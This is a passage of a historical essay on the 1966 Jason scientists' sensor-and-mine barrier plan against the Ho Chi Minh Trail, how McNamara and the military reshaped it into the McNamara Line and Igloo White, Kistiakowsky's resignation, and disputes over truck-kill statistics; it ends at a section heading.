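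The designers liked both areas partly because so few people lived there. They called the zone for foot traffic "virtually unpopulated" and put the density of the wider region at no more than about 20 people per square mile. The two zones cover about 2,300 square miles, so at that density as many as 46,000 people could have lived in them. The real number was probably much lower, since many of the villages were deserted. The designers did not estimate that number or how many civilians the mines and bombs would kill.

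The microphones also could not distinguish a soldier from a villager or a porter. Many of the porters were local people whom the North Vietnamese had hired or forced to work, and the scientists wrote that the system would function against them as well. They foresaw that the North Vietnamese might send porters ahead of the troops to set off the mines, but argued that this would probably make the porters flee and make it harder to recruit more. The scientists wanted to reduce the killing, yet they counted the fear of conscripted villagers as an advantage of the design.

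### What it would need

The monthly requirements are slightly higher in the report's summary than in its body because Deitchman and colleagues rounded their totals up.

| | Foot traffic | Trucks | Total in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel mines per month | 13 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| Noise-making bomblets per month | 25 million | none | 25 million |
| Cluster bombs per month | 3,250 | 6,500 | 10,000 |
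| Microphones per month | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Strike sorties per month (F-4) | 180 | 270 | 500 |
| Patrol aircraft in the fleet | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Cost per year | $340 million | $400 million | $800 million |

The microphone batteries lasted only two weeks, so half of the 1,600 microphones were replacements. Keeping eight patrol aircraft in the air at all times required a fleet of 68. Most of the money was for Gravel and cluster bombs. The $800 million did not include the cost of new factories, the aircraft or the loss of any that the North Vietnamese shot down. By October, McNamara estimated the cost at about $1 billion in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, for a version with a substantial ground barrier at its eastern end.

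For people who wanted less bombing, the most attractive number was probably the 500 strike sorties. The Pentagon Papers give the rate over North Vietnam that October as 12,000 attack sorties a month, and McNamara put the cost at $20 million per thousand. At that rate, a year of the barrier, estimated at $800 million, would have cost about as much as three or four months of bombing the North. The estimate left out some costs, so the comparison makes the barrier look cheaper than it would have been. The barrier also needed between 1,000 and 2,000 other flights a month to lay mines and monitor the microphones. Even so, if it had worked with so few strikes, it would have been much cheaper than Rolling Thunder.

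### How the authors expected it to fail

The scientists claimed only that their "preliminary concept" showed general feasibility and the scale of effort. Some of their doubts were about the hardware. They did not know whether Gravel mines would fall through a jungle canopy 80 or 90 feet high. They had heard of one experiment in Panama but were not sure its results were convincing. They also did not know whether the mines would survive a month in the damp. The existing dispensers dropped the mines too close together, and the noise-making bomblets had no dispenser.

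The scientists worried more about how the other side would respond. They were "pitting a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings", and they listed possible countermeasures. Soldiers could walk singly instead of in platoons, dig foxholes along the trail, lay a bamboo walkway over the mines, or fire mortars into the minefield to set off false alarms. Truck drivers could travel alone, so that each strike hit one truck instead of ten, or park a truck beside a microphone and leave the engine running.

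The scientists had answers to most of these countermeasures. An observer could tell a convoy from a lone truck driving up and down, for example, and the North Vietnamese would find it hard to locate every microphone and run hundreds of engines all day. The scientists were least confident about anti-aircraft guns. The North Vietnamese could find some of the microphones, fake a convoy, and wait with their guns for the aircraft. The scientists called this probably the most effective countermeasure and wrote that it needed "much more thought".

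The scientists were sure that some combination of North Vietnamese countermeasures would eventually defeat the barrier. They therefore proposed a "battle of the barrier", in which the United States would keep introducing new mines and sensors before the North Vietnamese had learned to counter the old ones. They thought a barrier of existing equipment was not worth installing without such a programme.

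The scientists' own timetable made it difficult to stay ahead of North Vietnamese countermeasures. The initial system would take about a year to install, and countermeasures might follow within a few months. Better weapons would probably take at least 18 months to two years from the start. The Americans could therefore have spent much of the second year operating a barrier that the North Vietnamese already knew how to beat. The scientists also wanted the first barrier to be laid suddenly and on a large scale, within about two weeks of the order. If the North Vietnamese met the mines a few at a time, they would learn how to deal with them before the full system was in place.

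Even a barrier that worked might only divert the traffic. The scientists thought North Vietnam could probably smuggle 100 men a day ashore among the fishing boats, or bring in supplies through Cambodia, where American forces could not even take photographs. It could also send boats down the Mekong, or push aside the Laotian army and build new roads west of the barrier, which would spread the ground war into a part of Laos that was then fairly quiet. The scientists hoped to shrink the war, but they acknowledged in the report's final paragraph that an effective barrier would leave a determined enemy the option of widening it.

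In discussing smuggling, the scientists thought that the main communist units in the South might need as little as 10 tons of supplies a day from outside, which one shipload a month could provide. But they expected trucks to bring 180 tons a day down the trail. Some of that was fuel and food for the trail itself, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, if the lower figure was roughly right, the barrier would have had to stop well over 90 per cent of the traffic before the fighting units went short. The scientists wanted to reduce supplies so far that what remained would be "insufficient for the enemy's needs". A 30 per cent loss rate could achieve this only if it deterred nearly everyone from using the road.

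Finally, it would be hard to know whether the barrier was working. The scientists estimated that the communists had about 100,000 men in the South. If 5,000 arrived each month, it would take 20 months to replace them all, so even a complete halt would hardly show for some time. Nobody knew how much food and ammunition the communists had stored. Trucks were easier to count, but a drop in their number might only mean that the North Vietnamese had switched to porters. The scientists warned that the United States might abandon a successful barrier because it saw no result, or that the North Vietnamese might settle into other routes before anybody noticed. They recommended putting more observers on the trail before the barrier went in, to give a baseline for comparison.

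This was a serious problem for the substitution argument, because good evidence that the barrier worked might take many months to gather, and the bombing would presumably continue in the meantime.

The report gives no overall probability of success, but Deitchman recalled that the scientists gave McNamara one in person that September, at Zacharias's house on Cape Cod. They told him the barrier had about one chance in twenty of success. That is much gloomier than anything in the report, in which the scientists thought they could reasonably claim to have the foundation of a system that would make infiltration much harder over the years. They may have been giving McNamara the odds of stopping infiltration altogether, or Deitchman may have misremembered the number. But the report contains enough reasons for pessimism to make some such warning believable.

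### What the report did not ask for

The 63-page paper by Deitchman and colleagues never made the barrier conditional on halting, or even reducing, the bombing of North Vietnam. Its four recommendations were to learn more about the trail, set up a task force to design the barrier in detail, speed up the development of mines that were hard to clear, and build up intelligence on how well the barrier worked.

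The scientists came closest to the subject in two places. In the introduction, they divided the war into six parts and said they would deal mainly with the overland supply route. The last part was the bombing of targets deep inside the North, "to interdict the supply flow" and to put pressure on Hanoi. Later, when they introduced the design, they wrote that the barrier would not necessarily replace existing efforts to reduce infiltration and supply, but "would most likely be added to them".

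The sentence may have referred only to the air operations in Laos, which the paper had just described at length. But the paper had also named interdiction as one purpose of bombing the North, so an Air Force planner could fairly have read the sentence as covering Rolling Thunder too. Neither reading supported replacing the bombing with the barrier.

The scientists also left open what should follow if the barrier worked. The United States might then press harder for negotiations, greatly increase its military pressure in the Highlands of South Vietnam, or both. The introduction shows some of their hopes: with fewer men and supplies arriving, the fighting might gradually shrink, casualties might fall, and there would be less risk of a wider war. South Vietnam could use the time to build border defences that it could maintain after the Americans left. Yet the scientists also presented the barrier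 as a more effective use of American air power and wrote that more had to be done "to advance our own strategy", so most of the proposal was also compatible with trying to win the war.

The Pentagon Papers, by contrast, state that the study group recommended the barrier as an alternative to the bombing. That account covers all four of the group's reports, which included a harsh assessment of the bombing and a separate volume of conclusions and recommendations. The case for replacing the bombing with the barrier came from reading the reports together. The scientists had divided the work among four teams, whose brief was to examine the war from a technical rather than a political standpoint, so the barrier team understandably left the bombing to their colleagues. But this meant that a commander could follow every recommendation in the barrier report and go on bombing the North as before.

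The scientists urged a single central direction for building the barrier. Its parts would come from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and they feared that the project would stall if each service set its own priorities and timetable. If the prospects still looked good after a few months, the task force would help the operating forces put the barrier in place. The scientists asked for no say in how those forces would then use it.

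## How did the military change the plan, and what could the scientists do about it?

The scientists presented their work to John McNaughton first, in late August 1966. He complained that their study of the bombing had not shown whether he had a winning strategy. Deitchman never forgot the remark, because McNaughton seemed to fault the study rather than reconsider the strategy.

McNamara, whom they met on or about 30 August, was much more encouraging. He stopped the briefing before it began, explained that he had read the report, and opened it at pages he had marked. He asked mainly about the barrier. He said that all the spending on bombing did not seem to be producing results, and that this was something new he could try.

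### McNamara's decision

On 3 September McNamara wrote to the Joint Chiefs that he was inclined to accept the plan, or a modified version, in principle. Three days later, if the date in a 1973 *Science* article is right, he went to Zacharias's house on Cape Cod to discuss it again. Gordon MacDonald recalled that the group spread maps on the floor and had drinks, and that "a dog kept crossing the demilitarized zone". Bridger treats this meeting as the point when McNamara decided, but his letter suggests that he had nearly made up his mind before he arrived.

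Kistiakowsky wrote in June 1968 that he had recommended more study, and that McNamara preferred to "gamble immediately on putting our rather sketchy proposal into effect". That fits the odds of one in twenty that Deitchman remembered. But the number depends on one man's memory after nearly forty years, and it is hard to reconcile with Kistiakowsky's optimistic forecasts, which McNamara cited to the President in September 1967 while admitting some scepticism about them. The scientists probably did warn McNamara clearly, but the exact figure is unreliable.

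On 15 September McNamara put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, an Army research and engineering officer, in charge of building the barrier. Starbird's organisation, Joint Task Force 728, used a deliberately dull cover name, the Defense Communications Planning Group (DCPG). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he had until 15 September 1967 to get a first version working, and McNamara later extended the deadline to 1 November. The scientists had asked for a task force under a single direction, and they got one with a great deal of money. In January 1967 the White House gave the project the highest national priority.

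The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) replied to McNamara's letter on 17 September, two days after he had given Starbird his orders. They were more polite about the barrier than they had been in the spring. They thought it might shorten the war, though they called the deadline "optimistic". But they noted that McNamara had not offered the barrier as a substitute for any major military effort in North or South Vietnam, and added, "They concur." They also asked him not to take critical munitions or strike aircraft from other operations to supply it. So less than three weeks after the briefing, the Chiefs had recorded their position that the barrier would be in addition to the bombing.

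They had also written that the sensors and munitions would be useful "regardless of the success of the entire project". Admiral Sharp doubted that the barrier would impede infiltration "even initially", but he also wanted its components developed whether or not anyone built it.

Kistiakowsky had a different understanding. McNamara had instructed Starbird to use a group of outside advisers and had named Kistiakowsky as one of them. When Kistiakowsky read this, he called McNamara from the office of Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser. He said that he opposed the administration's Vietnam policy and would lose his freedom to speak about it if he took the job. He would accept only if McNamara agreed that the barrier should be used to make the bombing of the North unnecessary. By Kistiakowsky's account, McNamara promised that if the barrier worked, he would try to use it to end the bombing.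 With this assurance, Kistiakowsky recruited several Jasons.

McNamara might still have been able to keep his word to both sides, because his promise to Kistiakowsky applied only once the barrier worked, and the Chiefs had agreed to nothing about what would happen after that. But the scientists were now relying on a private promise from one official, and the services that opposed replacing the bombing with the barrier would operate it and report on how well it worked.

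### The memo of 14 October 1966

McNamara proposed the barrier to President Johnson on 14 October, after another trip to Vietnam. He saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He thought the enemy was waiting for the Americans to tire, so the United States needed a military posture it could credibly maintain for as long as necessary. He recommended limiting American forces to 470,000 men, installing the barrier, levelling off the bombing, reviving the stalled effort to win control of the countryside, and pressing for negotiations.

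The barrier would cost about $1 billion and take 10,000 to 20,000 of the 470,000 men to build and maintain. McNamara conceded that it might not be fully effective at first. He thought even the threat of its becoming effective would help, and that the barrier would show America's only aim was to protect the South.

The design had already changed. The Jasons had treated a fence from their barrier to the sea as an optional extension, but McNamara described a ground barrier of wire, sensors, artillery and mobile troops as the eastern part of a single system. His reason was military, as North Vietnamese troops had opened new routes that summer across the demilitarized zone, the strip dividing the two Vietnams. But the scientists had relied on aircraft largely to avoid needing troops, which the ground barrier required.

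McNamara asked Johnson "as a minimum" not to increase the bombing. Attack sorties over the North had risen in less than a year from about 4,000 a month to 12,000, and he judged that the last 1,000 or even 5,000 of them no longer had a significant effect on the war. By that reasoning, Johnson could have cut the bombing by about 40 per cent with almost no military effect, but McNamara did not propose this.

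He did raise a complete halt several pages later, but for a different reason. Because Hanoi did not believe that the Americans wanted peace, he suggested that Johnson consider stopping all bombing of the North without conditions at a carefully chosen moment. Johnson could resume it if nothing came of the gesture. Alternatively, Johnson could shift the bombers away from Hanoi and Haiphong to the infiltration routes in the southern part of North Vietnam and in Laos, which would not necessarily have reduced the bombing.

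McNamara never connected the bombing halt to the barrier. In one way this was sensible, because he had just argued that the bombing did not significantly affect infiltration. If he was right, there was nothing for a barrier to replace, and waiting a year for one would only have delayed the halt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *JCS and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968*, states that he viewed the barrier as a possible substitute for Rolling Thunder, and Kistiakowsky's account of the telephone call supports this, but he was not making that argument to the president, who alone could order a halt.

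On 12 December McNamara tried a more modest argument, telling Johnson by telephone that since they had no winning plan, "we need to buy a little insurance", according to the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He wanted to prepare for the barrier and decide later whether to install it. He was also anxious not to order it "over the objection of all the military leaders", which gave those leaders considerable power over what he built.

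### The commanders' case

In the same call, McNamara told Johnson that most of the military leaders disliked static defence on principle and compared the barrier to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He said some of them also feared that the barrier would weaken the case for bombing the North. Both explanations for their opposition were probably true, but they leave out the commanders' practical arguments, several of which were good.

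Westmoreland argued that no fence works unless men cover it with fire, which could mean a battalion every mile or so. *The Story Behind the McNamara Line* (Brush, 1996) recounts that in 1964 he had himself proposed placing an international force across the routes in Laos. The French experience in Algeria supported his argument. The Morice Line, an electric fence with minefields and sensors that the French completed along Algeria's borders in 1957, cut infiltration by as much as 90 per cent. But the French had 80,000 combat troops behind it, and by the end of the next day these had usually found and destroyed any group that got across. Algeria's borders also had far less vegetation than Vietnam's, and the Jasons proposed to reduce infiltration through forest using aircraft and no troops.

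Admiral Sharp pointed out that soldiers manning a fixed line would be exposed to a mobile enemy on both sides. They had to guard all of it because the North Vietnamese could choose where to attack.

The Marines had the most to lose, because the line would run through their part of South Vietnam. Early in 1967 they already had six of their nineteen manoeuvre battalions just south of the demilitarized zone and were dangerously thin elsewhere. Lieutenant General Lewis Walt, their commander there, said in December 1966 that if he had the extra men the plan called for, he could do "a far better job" of sealing the zone without a barrier.

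In January 1967 Westmoreland's headquarters produced a detailed plan for the eastern part of the barrier. The strong-point line, as it was called, would be a chain of fortified company positions about 19 miles long, with wire, mines and sensors in front and artillery bases behind. Westmoreland expected that it would eventually need a division, an armoured cavalry regiment and supporting units. When the Joint Chiefs reviewed the plan, the heads of the four services recommended against it. They calculated that it would need more than 7,600 men beyond the authorised 470,000, plus some 11,500 American and South Vietnamese soldiers taken from other work. The total of about 19,000 was close to the top of McNamara's estimate, but his estimate had covered the whole barrier, and he had meant to find all the men within the authorised ceiling. The South Vietnamese government would also have to provide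 about 23,000 acres and move between 13,000 and 18,000 civilians.

The service chiefs also objected that all this would go into the north-eastern corner of South Vietnam, where there had been very little infiltration. That objection seems close to decisive, because most of the traffic that had worried the scientists was in Laos.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed with his colleagues. He accepted their figures, but replied that the eastern end of the zone might become an infiltration route, and that enemy activity might force the Americans to send more troops there in any case. Heavy North Vietnamese attacks nearby that April and May gave his argument some support. McNamara followed Wheeler's advice and in April approved 7,822 additional men for planning purposes, so the barrier had led to an increase in the troop numbers he had wanted to hold steady.

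The commanders had a weaker case against the part over Laos. It would take about 5,400 more people and 71 more aircraft, which was a lot for something untested but far less than the six or seven divisions they had predicted in the spring of 1966. They objected mainly to the schedule, because new equipment had to pass its trials and the governments of Laos and Thailand had to agree to the plan. On 17 April 1967 the Joint Chiefs asked McNamara to postpone the barrier by five months, to about 1 April 1968, but he refused.

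Colonel Robert Ginsburgh, who represented the Joint Chiefs on the National Security Council staff, wrote to Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, that the scientists would have been much less enthusiastic about the barrier if they had examined it as rigorously as they examined the bombing. This was partly unfair, because they had spent several pages on how the barrier might fail. But they had calculated its effect without any countermeasures and then discussed the countermeasures without numbers, an approach they would hardly have accepted from the planners of Rolling Thunder.

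### Building the strong-point line

The Marines did not want to build the line, and they started late. McNamara did not authorise the use of the construction resources until 13 June 1967, too late for the materials to arrive before the November deadline. Preparations had begun in May, when Marine and South Vietnamese battalions went into the southern half of the demilitarized zone to destroy North Vietnamese positions and remove some 10,000 civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history gives 163 killed on the allied side and more than 700 on the other.

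That summer the Marines began clearing a strip between 600 and 1,000 metres wide, within range of North Vietnamese artillery. According to an account quoted by Brush, the gunners shot at them "like clay pigeons in a shooting gallery". McNamara announced the project at a press conference on 7 September, and reporters soon called it the McNamara Line. That month the North Vietnamese began heavy attacks on the Marine positions. Westmoreland complained that the Marines were giving the work too little attention and doing it poorly, and they were ordered to improve it. A Marine officer predicted that the barrier would have to stretch "all the way to India", and that even then the North Vietnamese would probably burrow under it.

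In January 1968, when the line should have been working, the North Vietnamese were massing around the Marine base at Khe Sanh, near the Laotian border. Westmoreland gave priority to the base, and its defenders got the sensors meant for the line and found them very useful. The siege ended in April, but work on the line did not resume. That spring, a captain who had taken part in several operations in the area told a reporter he had read about the barbed wire and electronic devices but had never seen them. Melvin Laird, by then Secretary of Defense, publicly cancelled the line in March 1969.

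The strong-point line grew out of the Jasons' optional fence, and McNamara and Westmoreland made it a main part of the project. In their August 1966 report, the Jasons had put their barrier against men on foot in the hills to the west and in Laos, and relied on mines and aircraft. Brush and Air & Space Forces Magazine both treat the strong-point line as that barrier, but the report does not support this.

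### The system over Laos

The air-supported part survived but took longer than the scientists had hoped. Starbird's engineers found that the existing equipment the scientists had relied on was not good enough, and the DCPG became a large development programme with its own engineering directorate and contracts with companies such as Texas Instruments and General Dynamics. It also considered some strange ideas, such as training pigeons carrying explosives to land on trucks, but the pigeons could not distinguish communist trucks from others.

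Gatlin's 1968 Air Force report, *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, describes how the system worked at first. Sensors along the roads picked up noise or ground vibrations and transmitted a coded signal. An EC-121, a converted airliner circling overhead, relayed the signal to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there compared it with other intelligence to work out where the trucks were and which way they were going. They radioed this to an airborne command post, which could send a spotter plane to check the target and then attack aircraft to bomb it.

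The Jasons had wanted the patrol crews to direct the strikes themselves, without waiting for anyone to see the target. The Air Force added more people and another check. Commanders had reasons for this, since aircraft were scarce and the new sensors were not yet proven reliable. But convoys kept moving while the message passed from person to person.

The change also determined who was in charge. Starbird's plan of October 1967 included strike aircraft in the system but was vague about who would command them. The Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war over Laos, had settled the question for itself in August. Its planners wrote that the system would "augment the current overall interdiction program, not substitute for it". They regarded it as a source of intelligence and kept control of all the aircraft. The Air Force had been shaping its role from the start. *USAF Plans and Operations The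 Air Campaign Against North Vietnam 1966* (Van Staaveren, 1968) records that its staff worked with the other services on Combat Beaver, an air plan to support the barrier, between September and November 1966.

The part aimed at trucks began on 1 December 1967, about fourteen and a half months after McNamara's order, which was close to the Jasons' estimate of about a year. Westmoreland's planners lowered the aim of the part directed at men on foot, because they thought that finding and attacking walkers from the air was far harder than attacking trucks, and perhaps impossible. Instead of stopping the men, they hoped to kill some, disrupt their routes and frighten the porters. This part was to enter only a trial phase in November. It began on 20 January 1968, and the next day the Air Force extended it to the area around Khe Sanh.

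| The Jasons' design, August 1966 | What happened by early 1968 |
|---|---|
| Sensors, mines and air strikes against trucks | The Air Force began this part in central Laos on 1 December 1967 |
| Sensors, mines and air strikes against men on foot | A trial began on 20 January 1968 and was supporting Khe Sanh a day later |
| 68 patrol aircraft that monitor the sensors and direct strikes | 21 EC-121s relayed signals to Thailand, and 12 Navy patrol aircraft were available to plant sensors; the Seventh Air Force controlled the strikes |
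| Optional fence to the sea | McNamara and Westmoreland enlarged it into the strong-point line, and work stopped in 1968 |
| Sudden, large-scale installation | The two parts began seven weeks apart, after months of press reports |
| Constant development of new mines and sensors | Starbird's group did this with far more money than the scientists had expected |

Secrecy was a problem throughout. The task force kept changing the project's code names as they leaked, and the part over Laos became Igloo White only in June 1968. In late October 1967 the trade newspaper *Electronic News* published a detailed account of the sensors. Hornig called it "a shocking commentary on our security". The surprise the scientists had counted on was largely gone.

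### The scientists' committee

After meeting Starbird in October 1966, Westmoreland noted that he strongly favoured new devices but did not think it wise to have scientists "deeply involved in tactical employment". That division of labour would have been sensible for an ordinary weapon, but Kistiakowsky had joined because of how the barrier was to be used. The Pentagon also gave Westmoreland his own scientist, William McMillan, a chemist from the University of California, Los Angeles, who sympathised with his wish for heavier bombing.

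Kistiakowsky became Starbird's senior adviser, and an advisory committee of about ten scientists met regularly with Secretary of Defense McNamara. Its members included Gell-Mann, Goldberger, Garwin, Kendall, Zachariasen, Ruina and Harold Lewis, a physicist who also belonged to JASON. They could raise anything they liked with McNamara, which most critics of the war could not do, but they had no vote on the bombing and no authority over the aircraft.

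Much of the work was technical. In May 1967 Fitch and Lederman proposed a pencil-shaped mine with fins that would bury itself in a trail and leave only a plunger showing. Meanwhile, engineers from industry and the military laboratories were taking over development. Few of them had joined to end the bombing, and one remembered the project as "what you dream about".

Kistiakowsky kept pressing for a cut in the bombing. In a July 1967 memo he called the barrier "a tool for de-escalation" and argued that it could give Hanoi a way to reduce infiltration without appearing to give in to bombs. He therefore wanted the United States to cut the bombing drastically when it switched the system on. Early tests had made him doubt that the barrier would work well at first, but he did not want to delay a bombing halt until the results improved. He wrote that somebody would have to assert convincingly that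 the barrier would work "without really knowing that this is so".

His suggestion was remarkable because his own colleagues had criticised the bombing's planners for unfounded optimism. It also changed the substitution argument, in which the barrier would justify a bombing halt by stopping the traffic. Now the announcement of a barrier would have to justify the halt. Richard Neustadt, who belonged to the Cambridge group and shared its hopes, had warned in June that the barrier had to work, because otherwise American claims about it would not be credible.

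McNamara agreed with Neustadt on this. He told Kistiakowsky that policy could not change until the barrier had "proved itself militarily". That summer the Jasons studied the barrier again and concluded that it would be politically effective only if the bombing of the North stopped very soon after the barrier began operating. McNamara responded by asking for another study of the bombing.

On 11 September he warned Johnson that hopes for impressive early results might "create clamor to substitute the new anti-infiltration system for other military measures". He may have been reassuring a President under pressure from the Joint Chiefs, and he did not mention the bombing of the North specifically. Even so, a year after his promise to Kistiakowsky, he was describing something very like the scientists' purpose as a danger.

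### Kistiakowsky's resignation

By the autumn nearly everyone on the committee was disillusioned. In a letter to Kistiakowsky in June 1968, Zachariasen recalled telling him before a meeting that he did not want to help with a project that would be "merely an additional escalatory step". He recalled that Kistiakowsky had felt the same. Several members thought that if Kistiakowsky resigned, they should all leave together. Kistiakowsky and Kendall argued against this. Kistiakowsky thought each man should decide for himself, but he agreed to warn McNamara that a mass resignation was possible.

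In November he turned down an invitation from the Berkeley chemist George Pimentel to join an antiwar effort, because he did not want to harm the classified project he was working on. He added that the project would probably be "essentially a failure", and that he would then have to go into opposition.

History News Network's *Rethinking ‘McNamara’s War’* recounts that on 29 November Johnson announced McNamara would leave to run the World Bank. McNamara stayed in office until the end of February, but the announcement settled the matter for Kistiakowsky, because McNamara had been his only channel for policy advice and only McNamara had made the promise about the bombing. On 11 December Kistiakowsky wrote to him that most of the committee intended to resign quietly, and that he could not go on with work that, unless the policy changed, would "tend to further expand the war". The warning could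 hardly change anything by then, because McNamara was leaving.

Kistiakowsky announced his resignation at the committee's next meeting, on 13 January 1968. The truck system had been running for six weeks, and the part aimed at men on foot would start a week later. He kept his other advisory posts, including one with the President's Science Advisory Committee. He suggested that anyone else who left should criticise the war policy in general, not the barrier. Then he sent about a hundred acquaintances, many of them members of the National Academy of Sciences, a carefully worded letter that set out his views on de-escalation and hinted that he had resigned.

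He was discreet partly because much of what he knew was secret. He also hoped to work for a presidential candidate, most likely the Republican Nelson Rockefeller, and did not want to make himself less useful. He told a colleague that his resignation did not mean he had "grown long hair" and become a "peacenik". *Science* published the news in March despite his objections, and *The New York Times* picked it up.

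After Kistiakowsky resigned, about seventy people wrote to support him and one wrote to denounce him. Many of them were advisers themselves and felt they had to explain why they were staying. David Caldwell, a physicist on the barrier committee, agreed with him and had thought of resigning, but expected to have just as little effect from outside. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had advised the White House, had asked himself whether he would be more helpful inside the system or outside it, and concluded that "neither appears too promising". The biologist Max Delbrück praised the resignation but criticized Kistiakowsky for trusting McNamara.

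Bridger writes that a small group of disillusioned science advisers left government service quietly, as Kistiakowsky did. Most of the barrier committee stayed. Zachariasen wanted to resign at once but thought it would achieve little unless everybody went. When the remaining members met, very few were ready to leave immediately, and most preferred to wait a little while. At the end of March, Johnson announced he would not run for re-election, and they decided to stay because a new president might change the policy.

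## Did the sensor system stop supplies, replace bombing or spare lives?

Igloo White made the Ho Chi Minh Trail more dangerous for the people who used it, but it never came close to stopping the supplies. The bombing of North Vietnam ended in 1968 for reasons that had little to do with the sensors, and many of the aircraft then bombed Laos instead.

### How the system found a truck

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of four to eight beside a road, and each sensor had its own identity code. The most reliable type was a 31-inch spike that buried itself in the soil, leaving only its antenna, disguised as a weed, above ground. Every five minutes, a computer at the centre in Thailand printed a new sheet showing how long each sensor had been active in each of the last 50 minutes.

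In March 1968 Gatlin watched the officers, mostly lieutenants, who read these sheets. They looked for sensors that had come on one after another along a road, and worked out a speed from the distance and time. If the signals took five minutes to move 1.4 kilometres, for example, something was travelling at about 17 kilometres an hour, which suggested trucks. The longer each sensor stayed active, the longer the convoy. But thunder, gunfire and animals also set the sensors off, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine frogs were a particular nuisance.

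The officers seldom found out whether they had guessed right. In January 1968 they reported about 1,200 suspected convoys, and pilots confirmed 79. In 374 cases a pilot looked and saw nothing. In 328 others, aircraft were already attacking something in the area. In most of the rest, the weather was bad or no spotter plane was free. A pilot on his way to a suspected convoy often came across a real one and pursued it instead. Between 1 December 1967 and 24 March 1968 the centre sent out 3,964 reports. Pilots confirmed 446 of them, about one in nine, and aircraft attacked 370.

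This does not prove the other reports were wrong. It was the dry season, and pilots could already see more trucks than they had aircraft to attack, so Gatlin judged the system "almost redundant" for the time being. Aircraft destroyed 8.7 times as many trucks in December 1967 as in December 1966, or 3.8 times as many after allowing for the heavier traffic. McNamara had asked for a threefold increase in damage. But the Air Force had also brought in more spotter planes, better night-vision scopes and new tactics that year, and its analysts could attribute only part of the increase to the sensors.

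The sensors were also hard to place accurately. In the area meant for detecting men on foot, the Navy's patrol aircraft missed their aiming points by an average of 200 to 370 metres along the line of flight. The Jasons had expected a microphone to pick up their noise-making bomblets from only about 60 metres away, so errors this large made it impossible to lay the neat rows in their design. The patrol aircraft were slow and easy to hit. The squadron lost three of its twelve in combat, and the Air Force began using F-4 fighters to drop sensors instead, but their speed made accurate drops even harder.

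The equipment improved over the next few years. Operators could switch newer sensors on and off by radio to save the batteries, and two of the most powerful IBM computers then available held electronic maps of the trail. In a technique called Commando Bolt, controllers predicted where a convoy would be and gave pilots the coordinates to bomb in the dark. Nobody had to see the trucks, which was close to what the Jasons had proposed, but this also meant that nobody could tell whether the bombs had hit any. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, quotes General Alton Slay's doubt that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" this way.

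### Khe Sanh

The sensors had their clearest success at the siege of Khe Sanh, a battle they had not been designed for. By the end of January 1968 the Air Force and Navy had dropped 316 of them in the area for detecting men on foot, which by then included the besieged Marine base. Over the next two months the centre in Thailand identified 2,406 possible targets and passed nearly all of them to the Marines. Aircraft attacked 471, and the Marines confirmed shelling 136. Gatlin thought that many more attacks had gone unreported. The Marines credited the sensors with about 40 per cent of the intelligence their artillery planners received.

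Conditions at Khe Sanh suited the system much better than those on the trail. The North Vietnamese had to come to a known place, and the Marines could fire at coordinates without waiting for a pilot to confirm the target.

Deitchman considers the sensors "very instrumental in ending" the siege of Khe Sanh. He recalls that the Marine major who became the artillery officer there had visited the Jasons at Santa Barbara in 1966. They explained the trail and the barrier to him, so he knew how to use the equipment when it arrived. Deitchman is defending his own work, but he also credits the enormous weight of shells and bombs that fell around the base. Gunners used the sensors to decide where to aim, which was a real help to the roughly 6,000 surrounded men.

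His claim about the end of the siege is harder to judge, because it depends on what the North Vietnamese were trying to do. The major assault the Americans expected never came. At the end of January communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and Nalty counts the threat to Khe Sanh among the diversions that had drawn attention away from the cities. If the threat was mainly a diversion, it had served its purpose before the sensors could have done much to defeat it.

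The battle also interrupted the trial on the trail, because the Air Force moved the sensors to Khe Sanh before it could learn how well they located soldiers walking through Laos. The Gravel mines deteriorated too quickly in the heat and humidity to be of much use, as the Jasons had feared. From then on the Air Force concentrated on trucks, and it turned back to soldiers on foot only in the last months of the campaign, in early 1972.

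### Counting trucks

The Seventh Air Force ran Commando Hunt, a series of seven bombing campaigns against the trail, from November 1968 to March 1972. Four covered the dry seasons, when most of the trucks moved, and three covered the rainy seasons. The Air Force measured its progress largely by the number of trucks it hit.

Few people outside the Seventh Air Force believed its numbers. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, took about 30 per cent off the claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took off 75 per cent. The effect of each discount is large:

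| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| 1971–72 | 10,700 (destroyed only) | 7,500 | 2,700 |

The Senate staff were sceptical because the number of trucks claimed destroyed in the previous year was higher than the number the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Even the Defense Intelligence Agency's lower estimates seemed too high. When the agency entered its estimates for 1969 into a computer model of the North Vietnamese truck fleet, the modelled fleet fell to zero 14 times in the year, although real trucks kept coming.

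But the 75 per cent discount was also arbitrary, and some later evidence favours the Air Force. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, found a "rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. On this view, the North Vietnamese could lose more trucks in a year than they owned at any one time, because their allies kept replacing them.

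That answers the Senate staff's objection, but it does not make the totals credible. Nalty estimates that North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 36,000 in the first three dry seasons. Many of those were only damaged, and a repaired truck could be counted more than once. Even so, the claims could be right only if nearly every imported truck ended up wrecked in Laos, and North Vietnam also needed trucks for its own roads.

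North Vietnam's imports jumped in 1971, and some American analysts took this as a sign that the bombing was hurting it. Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely stocking up for the losses it expected in its March 1972 invasion of the South. Most of the new Soviet trucks had reached North Vietnam at least six weeks before the invasion.

### What reached the South

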